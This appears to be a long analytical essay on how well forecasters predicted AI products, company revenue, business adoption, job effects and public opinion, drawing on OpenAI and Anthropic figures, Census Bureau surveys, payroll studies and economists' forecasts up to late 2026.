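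OpenAI's staff had sensible reasons to expect less from ChatGPT. They knew the much more capable GPT-4 was coming, and according to Business Insider, Brockman later wrote that the team had expected the real excitement to begin then. They had also just seen Meta withdraw its language model Galactica because it produced false information. People used ChatGPT even though it also produced false information.

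OpenAI was still learning what ChatGPT was useful for after launching it. In February 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that summarising articles and long email threads had been far more useful to him than he had expected, according to Fortune (2023). He didn't think ChatGPT would replace web search, though he thought a later AI system might.

### Products that fell short

OpenAI has also expected too much of its products. In 2023, it launched plug-ins, which connected ChatGPT to web search and other companies' apps. Brockman now says they "didn't work at all because the models weren't ready", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI cofounder envisions "almost no interface" future where nobody learns software anymore*. A forecaster could have found this by testing the plug-ins.

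Tests would have been less help with Sora, the OpenAI video app that Altman called the "ChatGPT for creativity" moment. In December 2025, Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license 200 of its characters for use in Sora, Forbes reports. Three months later, OpenAI announced it would close the app. The videos had been good enough to attract Disney, so a lack of capability is a less obvious explanation for the app's failure. That month, OpenAI also dropped a planned chatbot for erotic conversations, five months after the plan became public, according to InsideHook's *OpenAI Won’t Proceed With Launch of Sexy Chatbot*.

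Customers don't always prefer the more capable model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o, so many people missed the older model that the company quickly brought it back. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, hadn't expected the backlash, according to Heath's *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*.

OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026, then stalled for two months. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that people familiar with the matter blamed the stall largely on the poor reception of GPT-6.2. GPT-6.2 Astra has one of the highest capability scores of any model, so a forecaster who had predicted that score correctly would probably have expected sales to rise.

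### Coding agents

Coding agents, which write, run and correct software with little supervision, have been the most profitable surprise since ChatGPT. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, has driven much of the company's growth, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

Forecasters had good reasons to expect coding tools to do well, and *AI 2027* predicted that they would. Coding tasks are often verifiable, and many of the customers are programmers, who can test the output themselves and start using a tool without waiting for their employer to reorganise.

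It was harder to foresee that coding agents would help Anthropic, which has far fewer users than OpenAI, overtake it in revenue. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom about 100 million (8.5%) pay, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and Anthropic $17 billion, so even an accurate forecast of user numbers would have ranked the two companies' revenue in the wrong order. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

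### Advertising

In 2024, Altman described advertising as a "last resort" for OpenAI's business. The company introduced adverts in ChatGPT in 2026, and by early December they were bringing in an annualized $3 billion, about 6% of the company's total revenue. OpenAI plans to show them more widely.

The low share of paying users helps explain the change. About 1.1 billion people use ChatGPT each week without paying, and $3 billion a year is less than $3 for each of them. A subscriber paying $20 a month brings in $240 a year. Advertising income could therefore grow a great deal, though nobody knows how many people would leave if they saw more adverts.

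On 3 December 2026, Brockman told OpenAI staff that near-term revenue would become the company's main measure of success, ahead of weekly users, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). He also told them to plan most projects around six months instead of two years, because "two years is an eternity in AI". An outsider who forecasts OpenAI's products three years ahead is therefore forecasting well beyond the period that most of the people building them are planning for.

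### Price per token and price per task

Developers who build on a company's models usually pay by the token. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest declines had begun only recently, so they were the least safe to extrapolate to future years.

Yet many customers are paying more than they planned. A Capgemini study found that 59% of executives at large companies intend to use more open models as AI costs exceed their budgets, Khaleej Times reports.

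Prices can fall while bills rise because newer models often use many more tokens. Reasoning uses up many of them, and an agent may read hundreds of files before it changes one. The cost that matters to a customer is

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate.

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 |
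| Tokens per attempt | 5,000 | 200,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.05 | $0.40 |
| Success rate on an easy task | 95% | 99% |
| Cost per completed easy task | $0.05 | $0.40 |
| Success rate on a hard task | 1% | 80% |
| Cost per completed hard task | $5.00 | $0.50 |

The price per token has fallen fivefold, but the easy task costs almost eight times as much as before and the hard task a tenth as much. Whether AI is getting cheaper or more expensive therefore depends on whether cost is measured per token or per task, and on which task.

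Checking the work can cost more than the tokens. If checking each attempt at the hard task takes $1 worth of a person's time, the cost per completed task is $105 with the older model and $1.75 with the newer one. A forecast based on token prices alone would miss most of that saving.

Customers can pay less for easy tasks by choosing a smaller model. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October 2026, costs half as much as two other models in its range and is meant for routine work such as processing invoices. Total bills can still rise if customers spend the savings on harder tasks, so a forecaster can't estimate a company's AI budget from the falling price of a fixed capability.

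Subscription prices show even less about costs, and no trend in computing costs would have predicted ChatGPT's $20 monthly price. Turley set it in a hurry because demand kept taking the service offline. He sent users a short online survey with four standard pricing questions, and many other companies then copied the resulting price, according to an interview quoted by Willison.

### What the companies projected

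Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so its accounts are now available. US rules require the filing for such a sale to include audited annual accounts, but quarterly figures are usually unaudited. Anthropic's results for 2023 to 2025 are therefore more reliable than its 2026 figures or OpenAI's numbers, many of which come from leaks and investor presentations.

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) gives Anthropic's own projections from 2025. According to Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026), OpenAI beat its 2025 revenue target, but it has done worse against its forecasts since then. Its sales at the end of November 2026 were nearly 20% below its outlook for the quarter, which implies an outlook of about $62 billion. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) reports that OpenAI will use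 about 80% more cash in 2026 than it forecast in February, which implies a forecast of about $25 billion. In December 2024, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it aimed to reach 1 billion users within a year.

| Projection | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: about $26 billion in annualized revenue in 2026 | $81 billion at the end of October |
| Anthropic: profitable by 2028 | Operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third |
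| OpenAI: 2025 revenue target | Beaten, with $13 billion |
| OpenAI: 1 billion users by the end of 2025 | About 800 million in November 2025 |
| OpenAI: about $62 billion in annualized revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 | $50 billion at the end of November |
| OpenAI: about $25 billion of cash used in 2026 | On course for $45 billion |

Anthropic knew its own customers and prices, but its revenue was three times what it had projected about a year earlier. OpenAI's latest miss was much smaller, but the projection was for a quarter that had already begun. The errors go in both directions, so a forecaster can't correct company projections by always raising or lowering them.

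A growing company's annualized revenue can also be much higher than the revenue it books that year. Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $81 billion in October, but if its monthly revenue stays at its October level, the company will book about $53 billion in 2026. OpenAI's version adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, so a temporary rise in usage can inflate it.

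OpenAI has told investors that its revenue could triple from about $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027. If it starts 2027 at $50 billion annualized, its revenue would have to grow about 11% a month to hit that total, reaching roughly $175 billion annualized by December. Its revenue grew about 14% a month between the second and third quarters of 2026, but hardly grew in October and November.

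### Which commercial figures are more regular

Anthropic's growth looks surprisingly steady in its annual accounts. Revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. It grew about 9-fold in the first year and 12-fold in the second, and the estimated $53 billion for 2026 would be another 12-fold increase. Extending the average growth of the first two years would have given a forecast of about $48 billion for 2026, within 10% of that estimate. Outsiders couldn't have made this exact calculation in January, though, because Anthropic hadn't yet published its accounts.

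The same method fails badly over three years. Two more years of 11.7-fold growth would bring Anthropic's revenue to about $7 trillion in 2028, roughly a quarter the size of the US economy. Its growth will have to slow well before then, and the past figures don't show when. Anthropic is also easy to pick as an example in hindsight, because companies that stopped growing attract less attention.

Total revenue has followed a steadier trend than each company's share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together booked about $17.6 billion in 2025 and are on course for about $88 billion in 2026, a fivefold increase. That is close to the 4.8-fold growth in annualized revenue in the AI Digest question for 2025, which also included xAI. Between 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's share of the two companies' revenue rose from 26% to about 60%, so a forecaster could have been nearly right about the total and still wrong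 about which company would lead.

Neither company can count on keeping its customers. Most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use, and many large ones have no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Meta, one of the largest, has been trying to use Anthropic's models less as it develops its own. Anthropic's costs are much more predictable than its revenue, because it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

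### The State of AI Report's record

The State of AI Report's one-year forecasts cover research, products, chips and politics, so they are a rough test of which subjects are easiest to predict. This table groups the 69 graded forecasts using the labels in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*. In the last column, a partial success counts as half a success.

| Category | Forecasts | Hits | Partials | Misses | Hits only | With half credit |
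|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 18 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 56% | 64% |
| Industry | 11 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 64% | 68% |
| Policy | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 43% | 64% |
| Hardware | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| Everything else | 25 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 40% | 50% |

Industry forecasts, which include products and adoption, did best, and hardware forecasts did worst of the four named categories. Most of the hardware forecasts were about deals, share prices and chip start-ups, and hardly any were about how much computing power would exist, so this result is only weak evidence against the idea that inputs are easier to predict than products.

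The number of forecasts is also very small. If industry and hardware forecasts were equally likely to come true, a gap in hits at least this large would still occur by chance 37% of the time. In July 2026, before the latest round of grading, industry forecasts scored 75% with half credit, and a single miss then lowered that to 68%.

Some forecasts were much easier than others. One correct industry forecast, from 2019, was that no self-driving company would drive more than 15 million miles that year. The leader drove about 1.45 million. An incorrect hardware forecast, from 2021, was that the chip-equipment maker ASML would reach a market value of $500 billion within a year. It ended up at about $165 billion.

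The State of AI Report grades its own forecasts and says it never edits their original wording, but according to its scorecard, it broadened one 2023 forecast the following year. The forecast was about a large AI company acquiring a chip company, and the new version also allowed it to build one. The report counted this forecast as a hit, and without it only two of the eight hardware forecasts would have succeeded.

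Several of the product forecasts failed for reasons that a benchmark wouldn't have revealed. One forecast from 2024 was that a video game built around generative AI would become a breakout success, and one from 2025 was that such a game would become the most-watched title on Twitch. Neither happened. Another was that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases made by AI agents, but no retailer was found to have reached that level.

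The State of AI Report says its misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2018, it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. This didn't happen until 2022, so even a three-year deadline would have been too short.

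## Adoption, jobs and public reaction

A popular product affects society only when it changes how people work, hire, travel or vote. A firm can buy an AI subscription in an afternoon but take years to reorganise around it, and laws and public opinion can speed up or stop the process. Several well-known forecasts were roughly right about the technology but wrong about these later changes.

### Why electric motors took decades to raise productivity

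Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990). *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* reports that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories around that time.

Factories had been built around one huge steam engine, which drove every machine through belts that all ran at the same speed, so owners stacked the machines on several floors around it, according to History News Network. Owners who replaced the engine with one large electric motor kept the same building and belts, and gained little. The large gains came when machines had their own motors and owners could arrange them in the order of the work. That took new buildings, different training and a lot of experiments. *General Purpose Technologies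 and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) dates the resulting surge in American manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War.

An office can have the same problem. Suppose an insurer's AI drafts a decision on a claim in one minute, but three managers still have to approve it, which takes two weeks. The customer waits almost as long as before. To shorten the wait, the insurer has to change who approves what, which a better model doesn't do. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, so each organisation may have to learn separately how to use AI.

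Effects can come much faster where little has to be reorganised. The same essay notes that copywriters and translators have already lost a lot of work. A client can replace a translator with a chatbot without changing anything else.

### Safety rules and the demand for cheaper work

Mistakes in medicine, lending or transport can do serious harm, so regulators and lawyers slow the adoption of AI there. The caution is often justified. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The tool took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly predicting sepsis from its treatment.

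Even when firms do adopt AI, a forecaster can't tell from its abilities alone whether they will employ fewer people. If workers produce more, the product gets cheaper and customers may buy more of it. In a simple model where the whole saving goes into lower prices,

employment afterwards / employment before = g^(ε − 1),

where g is how many times as much each worker produces and ε is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

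| Elasticity ε | Each worker produces 25% more | Each worker produces twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% fewer jobs | 29% fewer jobs |
| 1 | no change | no change |
| 1.5 | 12% more jobs | 41% more jobs |

A forecaster who underestimates AI will get the size of the effect wrong but can still get its direction right by judging demand correctly. The model also holds only if the work still needs a person, because more demand doesn't help workers when AI can do the whole job.

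### Forecasts about radiologists, cars, elections and office jobs

These four forecasts made claims about AI's effects on society by a rough or exact date:

| Forecast | Technical part | Timing | Social step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: AI will beat radiologists within five or perhaps ten years, so stop training them | Partly right | Too early | Wrong |
| Elon Musk, 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Wrong for 2020 | At least five years too early | Never tested on that scale |
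| Warnings that deepfakes would disrupt the 2024 elections | Right | Right | Mostly wrong |
| Dario Amodei, 2025: half of entry-level office jobs could go in one to five years | Open | Runs until May 2030 | No sign of it on that scale so far |

Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, was thinking of programs that read scans. Hospitals can now choose from hundreds of such programs, and some match specialists at finding a particular disease. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Suppose reading scans takes up 40% of their day (an invented figure) and AI takes over all of it. Each radiologist could then handle about 1.7 times as many patients (1 / 0.6). By the formula above, the number of jobs would fall by 23% if ε is 0.5 and rise by 29% if it is 1.5.

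American hospitals were short of radiologists in 2025, and training programmes offered a record number of places. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His advice could have worsened the shortage by leading doctors who finished medical school in 2016 to choose fields other than radiology.

Musk's forecast failed at an earlier stage, because Tesla's cars couldn't drive without supervision in 2020. Tesla began a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Its rival Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the slow progress to the danger of practising on real streets. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, and its losses did no harm.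 Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but developers have to limit their time on real streets until they are safe, and the process has taken more than two decades. One accident can also set a company back years. In 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, another robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and a year later General Motors stopped funding the service.

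The election warnings were right about what the technology could do, but the surge in AI fakes that many people expected didn't happen. In January 2024, a political consultant used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice in calls telling New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. Kapoor and Narayanan later reviewed 78 uses of AI in that year's elections, collected by the magazine Wired, and found that half weren't meant to deceive and that most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms around major elections. Both counts leave out fakes that nobody noticed, and neither measures how many votes changed.

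The warnings may have helped prevent the predicted harm. Within weeks of the Biden calls, US regulators declared AI-generated voices in unsolicited automated calls illegal, and election officials and social media companies had been preparing for deepfakes for months. If people prevent a disaster because someone predicted it, anyone scoring the prediction later can't easily tell it from a false alarm.

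Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. A manager who reads that AI will soon do junior analysts' work may stop hiring junior analysts before AI can do it. Amodei's forecast is especially hard to test because any fall in hiring may be partly due to forecasts like his. He also said only that the losses could happen and gave no probability, so his forecast is as hard to prove wrong as Aschenbrenner's prediction of AGI.

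### How many firms use AI

The best regular figures on business use of AI in the United States come from the Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of firms had used AI in the previous two weeks, and 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By early October the share using AI was 24.6%, so the firms' six-month forecasts were about right or slightly low.

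Large firms use AI more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated that an average of 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI over the six surveys up to early October, up from about 30% in February.

A year earlier, the same survey had seemed to show falling demand. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated that the share of Americans at firms using AI had recently fallen by a percentage point to 11%, with a sharp drop at the largest firms. Other sources also showed a decline, including a survey that found the share of Americans using generative AI at work had fallen from 46% in June to 37% in September. A forecast that extended those few months of data to 2026 would have shown flat or falling use, but use has risen steadily since.

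Nobody can measure exactly how wrong that forecast would have been, because the Census Bureau changed its survey question in November 2025. The question used to cover AI used "in producing goods or services" but now covers AI used in any business function, so a business that only uses a chatbot to draft emails also counts. The bureau changed the wording again in October 2026 because President Trump had ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

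In the first results with the new term, the share of firms that said they didn't know whether they used AI rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The share saying yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, but among firms that gave a definite answer it rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. Nobody has shown that the new term caused the rise in "don't know" answers. But a forecaster who wrote a three-year question about this survey in early 2025 would already have had to deal with two changes to its questions.

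These figures count a firm that used AI once in two weeks the same as one that used it all day. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Nine in ten executives said AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

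The same executives forecast larger effects over the next three years. On average they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%. These are totals for the whole period, so the productivity gain is less than half a percent a year. Employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Both forecasts can be checked in 2029, though it will be hard to tell whether AI or something else caused a change of less than 1%.

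### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most discussed evidence of job losses comes from the payroll records of ADP, which processes wages for employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms and ranked their occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with. They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

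Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. The study's headline figure of a 19% gap is the ratio between the two groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers' jobs in the most exposed occupations have disappeared.

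The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It was largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where they use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising.

Some competing explanations don't fit well. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back as interest rates rose, but the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations. It also kept growing long after rates peaked, and allowing for remote work doesn't remove it.

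Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Employment in more exposed and less exposed occupations was already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for the education each occupation requires, which could mean that graduates are struggling for another reason, or that AI affects graduate work most. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore call their results early, descriptive signs and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

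Research elsewhere is mixed. A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports that other studies in the United States and Britain have also found weaker hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI since 2022. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites research in Denmark that found a similar decline among young workers, but the decline was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI. If AI were directly replacing these workers, the decline should be concentrated in firms that use it, but it could be more widespread if firms hire less because they expect AI to improve.

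The payroll data allow a rough check of Amodei's forecast. If employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations kept falling at its average pace since November 2022, it would drop by about 15% between May 2025 and May 2030, far less than half. This group doesn't exactly match "entry-level office jobs", and the gap in the payroll data widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later. Even so, losses would have to accelerate sharply for his forecast to be right.

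### What economists expect if AI progresses quickly

Amodei also said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Many economists expect far less, perhaps because they doubt that AI will improve much or because they think even very capable AI would change the economy slowly. Karger and colleagues designed their study to distinguish between these two explanations.

A survey conducted from October 2025 to February 2026 covered 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast how they expected the US economy to develop, and then how it would develop if AI progress by 2030 were slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can do the work of any freelance programmer, paralegal or customer service agent, and robots can help in any home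 or factory. AI also does this work as cheaply and reliably as people do.

The table gives each group's median forecast of annual economic growth:

| Group | 2025–2029, as expected | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049, as expected | 2045–2049, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
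| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average, and moderate or rapid progress together a 61% chance. They still expected economic growth to stay close to the recent 2.4%. Their most common reason was that firms would adopt AI slowly, as they had electricity and computers. Even with rapid progress, they expected unemployment of only 6% in 2030. They did expect many people to stop looking for work by 2050, with about 10 million fewer people in the workforce because of AI.

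The forecasts for 2025–2029 are a weak test of what very capable AI would do. The rapid scenario gives AI until the end of 2030 to develop its abilities, so most of that period would come before they existed. The forecasts for 2045–2049 avoid this problem, and economists still expected growth of only 3.5%.

Karger and colleagues then broke down the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029. About 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about how fast the economy would grow given the same progress in AI, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how likely rapid progress was. Knowing in advance whether the rapid scenario would come true would reduce the standard deviation of the combined forecast only from 1.49 to about 1.46 percentage points.

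Part of the reason is that the economists' disagreement about the chance of rapid progress has little effect on their growth forecasts. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Moving 13 points of probability from the slow scenario, with median growth of 2.0%, to the rapid one, with 3.3%, raises the overall forecast by less than 0.2 points. The effect is small because most of the economists didn't think AI matters a great deal for growth. They disagreed more about how fast the economy would grow if progress were rapid, with the middle half of those forecasts running from 2.9% to 4.5%.

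The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite, that people disagree mainly about how good AI will get. Both conclusions could be right about different people. Economists who assumed rapid progress may have pictured quite different AI systems, and anyone who expected AI far beyond the rapid scenario couldn't say so in the survey. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed it, and they saw charts of past growth as they answered, which may have kept their forecasts close to past growth.

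The results of a model from Anthropic's research institute depend heavily on its assumptions. In the most extreme of three scenarios in the working paper by Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), AI does almost half of today's mental work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. The scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts. The important difference from the views of Karger's economists is how quickly firms put capable AI to work.

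By a rough calculation, the slower view implies that AI will make labour a few percent more productive by 2030. In 2024, by one estimate, people used generative AI in 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours, and this raised productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that AI saved a quarter of the time in those hours. Karger's economists expected AI to assist with 10% of working hours in 2030, or 24% with rapid progress. At the same saving, labour would be about 2.5% or 6% more productive in total, with much of the gain spread between 2024 and 2030. Growth of 15% a year would require AI to work mostly without people, so that its output no longer depended on how many hours they spent using it.

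### "AI as Normal Technology" and its critics

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor give the most developed argument for expecting slow change. They argue that AI will transform the economy over decades and that people and institutions will control how it does so. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their conclusion would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. Developers learn what an application needs only by watching people use it. Each round of this learning is slow in risky fields for safety reasons, and slow elsewhere because organisations are slow to change. Once a task is automated, it becomes cheap, and people move to work that AI can't yet do.

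They are also sceptical of figures that seem to show record adoption. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, while only 20% had a personal computer after three years. But computers were expensive and chatbots can be free, and most people who used generative AI did so only occasionally.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. We would see a slow start whether AI turns out to be like electricity or much more disruptive, so the small effects that executives report today don't settle the question.

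A harder objection for Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI might do the reorganising itself. Factory owners had to redesign their factories to suit electric motors, but an AI system that could do most office work might also work out new procedures for the insurer, test them on old claims and train the staff. A new insurer could build its business around AI from the start, with nothing to reorganise, and take the old one's customers. AI companies have even fewer obstacles, because they build the systems they use and need nobody's permission to use them for research. If METR is right that AI has already sped up Anthropic's research considerably, one important use of AI has spread within months.

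This objection is strongest for work done entirely on computers. AI can't shorten a five-year study of whether a drug prevents relapse, and it can't make a court or a regulator accept responsibility for AI's mistakes. The objection also depends on AI being able to do the reorganising unsupervised, and the low success rates on real work suggest it can't yet. Over two to three years, the normal view therefore seems the safer guide for hospitals, schools and most large firms, but a much poorer one for software companies and AI research.

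### Public opinion

Many people worry about AI without treating it as a priority. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Yet at the end of that year, fewer than 1% named computers or technology as the country's main problem. The AI Digest respondents expected a higher percentage, perhaps because they assumed that people who worry about AI would rank it above issues such as prices or immigration.

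That could change quickly if more people lost work, and public opinion would then affect how fast firms adopt AI. Karger and colleagues found that the public's economic forecasts differed only modestly from the economists', but the two groups preferred very different policies. A federal job guarantee had support from 57% of the public and 14% of economists, and a universal basic income of $1,000 a month had support from 48% and 37%.

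Even with support on that scale, the economists' median estimate was that both policies had less than a 1% chance of being in force by the end of 2026. They thought such programmes would become more likely if AI advanced rapidly, so a forecast of jobs in 2029 also depends on how governments respond to the first job losses.
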